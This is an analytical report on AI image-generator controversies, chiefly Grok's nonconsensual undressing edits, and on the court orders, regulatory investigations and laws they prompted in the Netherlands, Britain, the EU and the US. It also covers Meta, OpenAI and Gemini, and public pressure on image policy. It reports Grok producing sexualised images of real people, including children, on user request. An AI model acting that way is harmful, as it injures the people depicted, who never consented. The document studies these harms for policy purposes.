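Offlimits, a centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI in February because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered the companies to stop generating and distributing child sexual abuse material and images that undress people. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that this was the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual content made without consent.

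xAI had argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, and that it had tightened its safeguards in January. But in a demonstration on 9 March Grok could still undress people in pictures without their consent, and according to the director of Offlimits the judges therefore rejected the safeguards as insufficient, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) reports. xAI's general point is true, since no filter stops everything. It is a weak defence for a company whose filter fails in front of the judge.

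The order applies to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to images made or distributed there (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). X's geographic block depended on where the user was, so it would not protect a woman in Utrecht from a user in a country where such images are legal. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, concludes that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. xAI could instead verify where everyone in an uploaded photograph lives, but that would be far harder than refusing the edit. The penalty is €100,000 a day and would reach its €10 million maximum after 100 days of noncompliance.

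**Britain.** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It called X's measures of 14 January "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law also restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore least easily regulate the parts of Grok that X's January measures had left out.

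The case was still open in December. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that the regulator narrowed the investigation to illegal content in October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X corrected this at once, and Ofcom described the problem as not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. By December, it had not made even a provisional finding on the Grok images. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

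**The European Union.** The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. This investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentions Grok, and that one classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected that X should have assessed it. If platforms can choose which features their reports cover, they can leave out the riskiest one.

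The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over the design of its blue checkmarks, not Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's court challenge to that fine. A penalty over Grok would probably meet similar opposition.

Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and that 35 state attorneys general asked the company what it was doing to prevent images of real people made without their consent. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and xAI (by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence).

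Both states sued under consumer protection law. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. It argues that X misled people in January, because users could still make such images in the separate app and on the website, and that the payment limit "simply made that generation profitable". Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what their users create, but nobody yet knows how far it covers images that a service's own model generates. The states can largely avoid that question by suing over the company's own announcements.

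Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Both suits are new and draw heavily on press investigations, and no court has yet tested this claim. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. The evidence for intent is mixed. xAI marketed a "spicy mode" and gave Grok permissive instructions, but a company would also write such instructions if it mainly wanted to avoid annoying refusals and had given little thought to people in photographs.

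**National bans.** Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both bans came after the payment limit and before the block on edits. Governments lifted some of the bans once new safety measures were in place, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

### Meta's three days with Instagram photographs

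Six months after the Grok scandal, Meta made a different mistake about consent. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, the first of its image generators available through its Meta AI assistant. The tool could use photographs from any public Instagram account as references for new pictures, according to KIRO 7's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). Meta didn't ask users for permission, and those who objected had to opt out by turning the setting off, though some coverage called this an "automatic opt-in".

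People who make an Instagram account public agree that strangers may look at their photographs. Meta treated this as permission for strangers to make new pictures from those photographs. It also overlooked the other people in them, such as a bridesmaid in a friend's wedding album, who may have no Instagram account and therefore no setting to turn off.

Within two days Instagram was full of posts explaining how to opt out. The actor Hannah Einbinder criticised the feature, and on 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said that anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. It said it had wanted to give people control over how their public content was used but that the feature had "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

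Grok's critics were objecting to millions of existing pictures, whereas Meta's critics objected mainly to the default itself, before any comparable scandal. After Grok, they did not have to explain what might go wrong. Meta also gave up fairly little in the withdrawal because it kept Muse Image. The generator accepts photographs as input, so Meta ended only its automatic supply of other people's pictures, and the rules on photographs that users supply themselves became more important.

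OpenAI had faced much the same objection in October 2025 over its video tool Sora 2. It kept the product but moved towards opt-in for fictional characters. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA, several talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose face and voice had appeared in Sora videos without his permission. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and said it had required opt-in for voices and likenesses from the start. If so, its controls failed to enforce that rule in Cranston's case, as Microsoft's had failed in Swift's.

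Dead people can't opt in to the use of their likeness. OpenAI stopped Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that month after his estate complained. For historical figures, it relied on relatives or lawyers to opt out, which does little for those who have neither.

### When the injured person is not the user

The complaints about DALL·E 2 and Gemini were mostly about pictures that failed the person who requested them or misrepresented a group. When Grok undressed a woman in a photograph, the person who typed the request got what he wanted. Grok was therefore doing well on alignment with users, which means how closely images and refusals match what the people making requests want. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and they may not have been the only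 cause, but X could not have learned from such figures that something was wrong.

The person in the photograph has no comparable way to object. She didn't type the prompt, so she can't reword it or choose another setting, and she has no xAI subscription to cancel in protest. She may not know that the generated image exists. The targets in January included Sweden's deputy prime minister, a Holocaust survivor, and Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

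Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7 percent of the people targeted in February and March as private individuals, nearly as many as the 23.9 percent who were celebrities. About four fifths of the targets appeared to be women. Private individuals usually have to find the images themselves and persuade the platform to remove them, without the publicists and unions that can complain for celebrities.

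Many of the people targeted used X, and St. Clair paid for it, but by her account being a customer did not help her. She said that after she spoke out, X removed her paid verified status without telling her or refunding the fee.

The Grok case doesn't fit a simple choice between permissive and restrictive generators because wrongly refusing a request and wrongly complying with one affect different people. A customer whose harmless request is refused can at least complain to the company, but when a generator complies with a request to undress someone, the harm falls on a person whose consent the company has no commercial reason to seek.

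### What each remedy protects and what it costs

The companies tried four kinds of remedy, and they differ in who gains protection and which harmless uses disappear.

| Remedy | Whom it protects | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit (Grok, 9 January) | People whom only non-paying users would have targeted | Everyone who doesn't pay loses all image tools, including harmless ones |
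| Block on a type of edit (Grok, 14 January) | Anyone depicted, if the filter recognises the request | People can't make such edits of themselves or of others who agreed |
| Opt-in (Sora 2) | Everyone who has not agreed, including people who have never heard of the product | Users need permission first, which limits satire and pictures of the dead |
| Removal of the feature (Muse Image) | Everyone, but only from that feature | Nobody can use it, even with full consent |

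A hypothetical example shows how restricting edits to paying subscribers differs from filtering requests. Suppose users request 10,000 edits of real people a day, 300 of them abusive, and subscribers make a tenth of both the harmless and the abusive requests. The subscriber restriction would stop 270 abusive edits and 8,730 harmless ones, or about 32 harmless edits for each abusive one. A filter that catches 80 percent of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless ones would stop 240 abusive edits and 194 harmless ones.

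The payment limit leaves fewer abusive edits, 30 compared with 60, and a company can introduce it quickly without training a filter. That makes it defensible as an emergency measure, but switching off the editing of real people would have been better. It would have stopped the remaining abuse and let free users keep making other pictures, such as dragons. If subscribers are more likely than other users to make abusive requests, which St. Clair's experience makes plausible, the payment limit protects even fewer people. Charging for access also gives the company revenue from any abuse that continues.

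Legitimate demand for the blocked edits is modest. A swimwear shop may want to show its own model in a swimsuit of a different colour, and someone who has lost weight may want to see herself in a bikini before she buys one. Both would have to use another tool. A filter can't detect consent, so a block that protects people from unwanted edits must also stop some consensual ones.

The main advantage of an opt-in rule over a filter is that it deals with consent directly. It also protects people who have never heard of the product, whereas an opt-out such as Meta's leaves their likenesses available for use. But the system must be able to recognise those people, and to check reliably that the person who agrees is the person depicted. Sora's "characters" require people to let OpenAI store a copy of their face and voice, which some would reasonably prefer not to do.

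A strict opt-in would also rule out many innocent pictures. A user who wants to brighten a photograph of her late grandparents can't get their consent, and nobody would ask every stranger in the background of a holiday snapshot. Consent to one use also doesn't imply consent to another. Someone who is glad to appear in a friend's birthday video may be horrified to appear in a sexual one. The most workable policy is probably to block sexual edits of real people whatever the user says about consent, require an opt-in for realistic new scenes, and apply much looser rules to ordinary retouching. This would still inconvenience the swimwear shop, although it could hire a photographer instead.

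None of these remedies removes images that already exist. Engadget reported that on 15 January, after both of X's measures, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and that some image files remained online after X had removed the posts. For everyone else, takedown usually depends on the victim's own report. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which X quickly removed sexual images that researchers reported as copyright violations, but in three weeks removed none of those they reported as nonconsensual.

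## How governments turned the complaints into rules

Most of the limits companies announced after complaints were voluntary, so companies could later relax them. Governments have since turned two of the complaints into rules. The outcry over Gemini's historical pictures contributed to conditions that AI systems must meet before the US government may buy them. Complaints about fake sexual images led to criminal offences, removal deadlines and a European ban on some AI systems.

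### An order about pictures that applies to text

On 23 July 2025, 17 months after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, an instruction to federal agencies titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI and gives three examples, two of them about images. In the first, a model drew popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex. In the second, another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The order names no company, but the first example matches Gemini and the second resembles complaints about it.

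The order states as fact that the first model altered the figures because its training put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was wrong. Both accounts describe a deliberate effort to increase diversity, but only the order's implies that someone knowingly accepted the historical errors. The Founding Fathers are also a weak example, since a reporter for The Verge who tried that prompt in February 2024 got almost only white men.

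Despite this evidence, the order's requirements apply to large language models (LLMs), which it defines by their ability to give "natural-language responses to user prompts". Agencies may buy only LLMs that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
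- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys and says Washington should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. Google could therefore offer the public a version of Gemini that violated both principles, as long as it didn't sell that version to an agency. A vendor that breaches its contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay for shutting the system down.

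### Whether the order reaches image generators

The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to obtain at least four things from anyone selling an LLM: its acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask about system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model), the outputs that safety filters restrict, and bias test results.

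The memo's last paragraph covers image generators. An agency buying tools for image, voice or multimodal generation must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request, but the agency decides whether the two principles themselves apply to such a tool. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, likewise requires the department's contracts to include the principles for LLMs, and for other models only if the department decides that the principles should apply.

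A standalone image model is thus largely outside the order, but an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is harder to classify. Suppose a federal employee asks an assistant for "a Viking" and a language model expands the request into a detailed prompt. If the language model had a hidden instruction to vary the race of everyone it described, that prompt would be LLM output shaped by a judgment the user could not see. On this reading, the order covers the step that probably caused Gemini's failure, but not the defaults that an image model learns from its training data, which were the subject of the complaints about DALL·E 2. Showing users the rewritten prompt might be enough to comply.

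The minimum documents might not reveal such an instruction. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, for example, would not reveal it, so an agency would also have to ask for the system prompt.

Contract terms have also changed as vendors objected. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, had drafted a clause barring AI systems from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. In a contract that included an image tool, the clause could have overridden parts of the vendor's content policy. GSA dropped it from the next draft, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to that draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The "unbiased AI principles" were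 among the disputed terms.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly omits that phrase and drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately, though the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause covers chatbots, assistants and other products in which an LLM is a material feature (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A day later the Pentagon took the opposite approach in a memo, reminding purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and supplying contract language for enforcing the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

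The best-known corrections to image generators came before the order, so it can't have caused them. Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024, and by March 2025 OpenAI was testing whether its generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. Later effects would be hard to detect from outside, because a company can show an agency its system prompt privately and can use different instructions for federal and public customers.

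### Three kinds of law on sexual images

A law against fake sexual images can regulate how a company designs its generator, what a user does with it, or how quickly a platform removes the images. The American, British and European laws combine these differently.

| | Generator's design | User's act | Platform's removal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | None | Publishing a fake, or threatening to | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
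| UK, several acts | Offence to make or supply a nudification tool | Offences of requesting, creating and sharing | Within 48 hours of a report |
| EU, amended AI Act | Ban on systems meant for such images, or lacking adequate safeguards | Ban on using a system for this purpose, mainly affecting organisations | None in the ban itself; the Digital Services Act regulates platforms |

**United States.** The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025, seven months before the surge of Grok images on X. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person did not consent and that the publication caused harm or was intended to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is a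 minor.

The Act also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, which applies to services that mainly host content from their users or regularly publish intimate images without consent. A social network such as X clearly fits the first description, but an app in which people make images privately may fit neither. The Act does not require companies to stop their generators from making such images.

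**United Kingdom.** By 2025 Britain had already made it an offence to create, request or share intimate deepfakes without consent, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added an offence aimed at suppliers, in force since 29 June. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a thing, such as a program or online service, for use in generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the thing was made or supplied for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and company officers are also liable if they consented to or connived in the offence.

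The test clearly covers an app with a name like "Undress Anyone". It is less clear how a court would apply it to a general assistant that makes mostly harmless images but will also produce a fake nude of a real person on request. If the offence applies, the supplier can defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. A company with strong filters is therefore in a much better position than one that only forbids such images in its terms.

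The same Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Parliament's wording, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), requires "proportionate systems and processes" for this. The duty may take effect on a different date from the supplier offence, because sections of the Act can start at different times.

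**European Union.** The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the EU's AI Act that has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images that show, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. A company may not put a system on the market if it intends the system to produce such material, or if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate.

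The second condition makes the ban relevant to general image generators. The amendment's explanatory text lists measures that a company could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. When a user finds a way around them, the company must fix the problem as far as is reasonable. xAI argued in the Amsterdam court that no filter stops everything, but that argument would not be enough under the new ban.

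Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million, compared with the Amsterdam court's maximum of €10 million.

Not all of these laws originated in the Grok scandal. The American Act preceded it. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), British ministers attributed their supplier offence to an existing strategy on violence against women and an amendment by Baroness Bertin. The case for Grok's influence is strongest in the EU. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the EU's member governments and Parliament added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then Grok had produced millions of sexualised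 pictures, and several European regulators had opened investigations.

### One request under all three kinds of rule

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to an AI assistant, types "show her naked", and posts the result on a social network.

The design rules apply before he has typed anything. If requests like his regularly succeed and the company lacks adequate safeguards, it is already violating the EU ban, whether or not the woman complains. In Britain, prosecutors would first have to satisfy the reasonable-person test, and the company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. The American Act imposes no duty at this stage.

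In Britain, it is an offence to ask an image generator for an intimate image of someone without their consent, and a separate offence to create one. In the United States, doing either does not break the Take It Down Act if the user keeps the picture on his phone. The EU ban does little against individual users, because the AI Act's rules for users generally exclude private, non-professional use, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

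Once he posts the picture, he may be guilty of the American publication offence and the British sharing offence. But the American Act's 48-hour limit for removing it starts only when the woman, or someone she has authorised, sends the platform a signed written request that identifies the image. If he posts it on Monday morning and she finds it and sends the request on Wednesday morning, the platform has until Friday morning to remove it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, though a cropped version may need another request.

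Removal requests are poorly suited to abuse on the scale of January 2026. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured, Grok would post about 320,000 suggestive or undressing pictures in 48 hours. Only some would meet the legal definition of an intimate image, but each person depicted would have to find and report her own. It is also unclear who the publisher is, since Grok's account posted the pictures in reply to users. The American offence requires a person to "knowingly publish" the image, and the Act contains no special rule for a chatbot that posts images.

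The EU ban would probably not apply to a picture made with the prompt "put her in a bikini". It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. Exposed buttocks count as intimate, however, so the cut of the bikini could matter. The scandal helped to produce the ban, but many of the pictures that caused the scandal showed people in swimwear and would thus remain legal under it.

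### Durable promises and their costs

The main argument for legislation is that it also binds companies that can ignore public criticism. Google had a reputation to protect when people mocked Gemini's images of Vikings, but the anonymous developer of an undressing app doesn't have the same reason to care about bad publicity. A statute also still applies after the news coverage stops. And when someone uses a generator to make a fake nude of a woman, the law gives her a claim even though she isn't the company's customer.

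The rules on federal purchasing are much less durable. The budget office's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it, and a later president could revoke the order with a signature. GSA softened its contract clause within a year of the memo.

The order also shows how a government can write one political view into a definition of neutrality. It lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. An official could call it manipulation if a company instructs its generator to draw women as 40 percent of doctors, their share of the profession, but might see no problem if the company does nothing and the generator draws men nearly every time. That treats the training data as neutral, although it is only one of several possible targets. Another administration could define neutrality as equal representation and refuse to buy generators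 that fell short.

Supporters of the order can reasonably reply that the government is a customer and can choose what to buy, and that wanting a picture of a medieval pope to be historically accurate isn't partisan. The order also tells the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or specifications. Under these terms, a company could keep a diversity intervention if it was open about it. But removing such interventions wouldn't guarantee accuracy, since DALL·E 3 made many historical errors even from the plain prompts that Wan and colleagues tested.

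With sexual images, the main risk is that companies will refuse legitimate requests. A company may be fined or prosecuted for allowing an illegal image, but refusing a legitimate medical illustration will at most annoy a customer. The American Act creates a similar imbalance for platforms, penalising them if they fail to remove an image after a valid request but protecting them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Someone could exploit this to remove a picture that merely embarrasses him, and the platform would have little reason to resist.

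The European ban exempts cartoonish pictures, virtual try-on tools that don't expose intimate parts, and medical uses to which the person depicted has consented. Retouching a nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body. But because filters can't detect consent, most general assistants will probably refuse all nude edits of real people. That is a small loss compared with the abuse they would otherwise permit. Refusals of beach photographs, breastfeeding guides and classical nudes would be harder to justify, and the ban doesn't require them. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies still have to decide how cautious their filters need to be.

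## How public pressure becomes a policy change, and what it misses

Governments took months or years to turn complaints about AI images into law, but companies often changed their generators within days, usually after news outlets covered a picture someone had posted online. This pressure works much better for failures that are easy to show in a picture and share, so a company that relies on it will tend to fix those.

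### From a screenshot to a changed product

Users on X posted Gemini's pictures of German soldiers, reporters reproduced some of them, and Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people the next day. With Grok, the British regulator Ofcom stepped in before the first limit on image generation.

Many complaints die out before they lead to a policy change. A user needs something to post, and an absurd picture spreads further than a description of a failed request. Reporters prefer a failure they can reproduce with the same prompt. Executives have to decide whether the story threatens the product, and a regulator can act only if some law covers the problem.

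Ananny and Gillespie, in *Public Platforms*, call such events "public shocks", meaning incidents that draw widely visible criticism, call into question how a platform basically works, and put pressure on its owners to behave differently. Sometimes the people affected complain first and look for a larger audience, and sometimes the press speaks for them. Commentators then join in, often with a broader argument they already held, as several of Google's critics did in 2024.

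Their main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in October 2012, demand for cars rose and Uber's pricing algorithm reportedly more than doubled many fares. Users complained on Twitter, the press covered the story, and Uber halted the increases on 1 November. New York's attorney general investigated, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its prices in emergencies. It extended the cap to the rest of the United States but not to other countries. That December, when a gunman took hostages in Sydney, fares out of the area rose to as much as four times the normal price.

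Ananny and Gillespie describe the cap as an exception. Many shocks end this way, with the company keeping its usual practice but suspending it in special circumstances. They argue that this can even strengthen the usual practice, because people debating prices during hurricanes take for granted that surge pricing is fine the rest of the time. Someone also has to decide when the exception applies. Uber later said it would cap prices in a New York blizzard only if the authorities declared a state of emergency.

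Companies that make image generators have no such authority to consult. When Google promised to adjust Gemini for historical prompts, it took on deciding what counts as historical. A prompt for a Viking counts, but it is less clear whether a prompt for an office in 1995 does. X's limits on Grok in January 2026 also resembled an exception, since they stopped certain edits on X but not in the separate app.

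### How quickly companies acted

The table compares the main controversies. The number of days depends heavily on when the count starts, so each entry gives its starting point.

| Controversy | Who complained | Days to first action | First action | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2's stereotypes, 2022 | Journalists, researchers, early users | 103 from release | Hidden words added to prompts | No; OpenAI developed the method further for DALL·E 3 |
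| Stable Diffusion 2.0's missing people, 2022 | Users | About 14 from release | Looser filter on training data | None known |
| Fakes of Taylor Swift made with Microsoft Designer, 2024 | Journalists and members of the public | A few from the viral posts | Stronger filters | None known |
| Gemini's historical pictures, 2024 | Users on X, journalists, politicians | 21 from launch, 1 from the soldier pictures | Pause on pictures of people | Yes, in stages from August 2024 |
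| OpenAI's broad refusals, 2025 | Users and developers | No clear start | Looser rules on public figures and hateful symbols | Partly, with stricter rules for video |
| Likenesses in Sora 2, 2025 | Estates, studios, unions, agencies | A few from launch | Promise of opt-in for rights holders | None known |
| Grok's undressing edits, 2026 | People depicted, researchers, regulators | 8 or 9 from the start of the surge | Limit to paying users | No; X added further limits |
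| Instagram photographs in Muse Image, 2026 | Instagram users, an actors' union | 3 from launch | Feature withdrawn | None known |

The fastest actions were mostly to switch something off or restrict access to it. Google paused a feature overnight but took six months to restore it to a first group of users. Meta withdrew its Instagram feature three days after launch, which was simple because the rest of Muse Image worked without it. OpenAI took more than three months to address a complaint about what DALL·E 2 drew by default, which it couldn't resolve by turning off a single feature.

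Complaints about excessive caution generally took longer to have an effect. Stable Diffusion was the exception, perhaps because its users could keep running the older version.

Only Gemini's row shows a clear reversal, and even there Google brought back a repaired feature. More often, companies add a new control on top of the old one. Comparing companies or products reveals sharper reversals. OpenAI responded to critics in July 2022 by adding hidden text to prompts, and 19 months later a similar technique probably caused Google's scandal.

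The table of famous controversies also leaves out every complaint that led to nothing, so it makes public pressure look more effective than it is. For example, the developer who could not get a picture of a television aerobics class posted the error message on OpenAI's forum, but no newspaper covered the complaint.

### Does bad press change policy?

The best statistical evidence comes from social media. Researchers counted 252 substantive changes to the user policies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between 2007 and early 2021. They compared the timing of these changes with 19,560 articles about the three platforms from 26 American and British news outlets. Software classified about a third of the articles as negative.

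Each extra unit of negative coverage since a platform's last policy change was associated with a 6 percent relative increase in the likelihood of another change. If a platform had a hypothetical 10 percent chance of changing its policies in a given week, one more unit would raise that to 10.6 percent. The increases compound, so ten units would raise the likelihood by about 79 percent. The association was strongest in the first three months after the last change and lasted about 32 weeks.

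Some of the other results are surprising. A platform was less likely to change its policies when a competitor had just done so, which does not fit well with the idea that companies copy each other under pressure. The platform's own profits made no detectable difference. Coverage criticising a platform's policies had no stronger effect than negative coverage in general.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the negative coverage caused the policy changes. A third event, such as a foreign influence campaign, might have caused both. It seems less likely that the policy changes caused the negative coverage, because they did not predict more negative articles in the following four weeks.

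The study's method has two larger problems when applied to image generators. The researchers did not examine what the changes said, so they counted a rule that answered the critics the same as one that had nothing to do with them. They also counted only changes to published documents. That approach would have missed Microsoft strengthening Designer's filters under a code of conduct that already banned the images, and OpenAI altering DALL·E 2's prompts without announcing a new rule.

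In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to record what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI controversies. Those responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51 percent. A company changed the system's design in about 11 percent and permanently withdrew a product or feature in about 4 percent. People who had been harmed were most visible in protests and lawsuits, and almost never took part in redesigning the system.

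Companies evidently talk more often than they act, but it is uncertain by how much. The repository draws mainly on news reports, which would miss a filter change that a company made without telling anyone. The language model's labels for actions also matched those of human coders only 87 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could considerably change the figure for a rare response such as withdrawing a product.

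These percentages also don't measure the effect of an outcry. Xiao and colleagues found public outcry in 95 incidents and design changes in 112, so at least 17 of the changes followed incidents with no recorded outcry. Lawsuits, regulators or a company's own staff may have prompted those. The published totals don't show how often companies redesigned their systems with and without an outcry, so we can't tell from them whether outcry helps.

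Companies' public statements can also explain little. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in another database, whose editors had tagged reports as "responses" for 48 of them. Only five of those reports were official, proactive statements from a developer or from the organisation using the system. One was Google's post on X about Gemini. According to Richards and colleagues, the five statements expressed an intention to improve but didn't explain what the company had learned. That criticism fits the post on X, but Google's fuller account two days later named two separate faults, though it still left out how Gemini altered prompts.

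They also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation, but when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public, the company published a blog post. The image controversies fit this pattern reasonably well. Studios and talent agencies obtained promises from OpenAI within weeks, while many women in Grok's pictures had to report each image themselves.

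### The case for listening to an outcry

A company can learn things from an outcry that its own tests missed. People make billions of images a week, and no group of testers will think of everything they ask for. Users asked for a person holding a sign and discovered that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. OpenAI says it revises its Model Spec as it learns from public feedback and from how people use its models. Joanne Jang defended the looser image rules of 2025 partly by arguing that OpenAI could revise them after release.

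Complaints can also reveal that a company has misunderstood its agreement with the public. Ananny and Gillespie argue that people who join an outcry are applying moral standards that the market leaves out, not reacting mindlessly, and that their anger shows where they thought the limits were. Meta ran into such a limit within three days of launching Muse Image.

People who have never used a product can also protest against it, and a company that listened only to its customers would miss their objections. The Associated Press reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their Instagram settings to protect their likenesses. Those actors had a complaint about Muse Image even if they had never used it.

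This argument is weaker when the company could easily have found the fault beforehand, as Google could have with Gemini's Vikings.

### Why scandals are a poor count of failures

Some failures are far more likely than others to become news. In an invented example, a generator produces 100 offensive images and wrongly refuses 50,000 harmless requests in the same month.

| | Offensive images | Wrongful refusals |
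|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 100 | 50,000 |
| Chance that each one spreads widely | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expected scandals | 1 | 0.5 |

The offensive images caused twice as many scandals as the wrongful refusals, although the refusals were 500 times as common. An executive who judged the system by its press coverage would conclude that it was too permissive.

By the same figures, one offensive image is as likely to cause a scandal as 1,000 wrongful refusals. Suppose a stricter filter cuts offensive images from 100 to 50 but adds 20,000 wrongful refusals. Expected scandals fall from 1.5 to 1.2, so the change looks like a success, even though the company refuses 400 more harmless requests for each offensive image it stops.

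Most users would probably put up with 400 refusals to prevent one sexual fake of a real person, but not to prevent one slightly tasteless cartoon. The chance that a picture spreads is a poor measure of its harm, because people share funny, absurd or politically useful pictures as readily as seriously harmful ones.

Publicity can also understate harm. A fake nude that circulates among 20 pupils at one school may devastate the girl it depicts without ever reaching a journalist. Its chance of causing a scandal is close to zero, so a company guided by scandals would give it almost no weight. Such cases do sometimes become public. Richards and colleagues describe a New Jersey high school where parents organised after hearing that pupils had circulated fake nudes of female students. The police investigated and the story reached the British press, even though nobody had recovered the images. That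 publicity depended on a group of determined parents, which most victims don't have.

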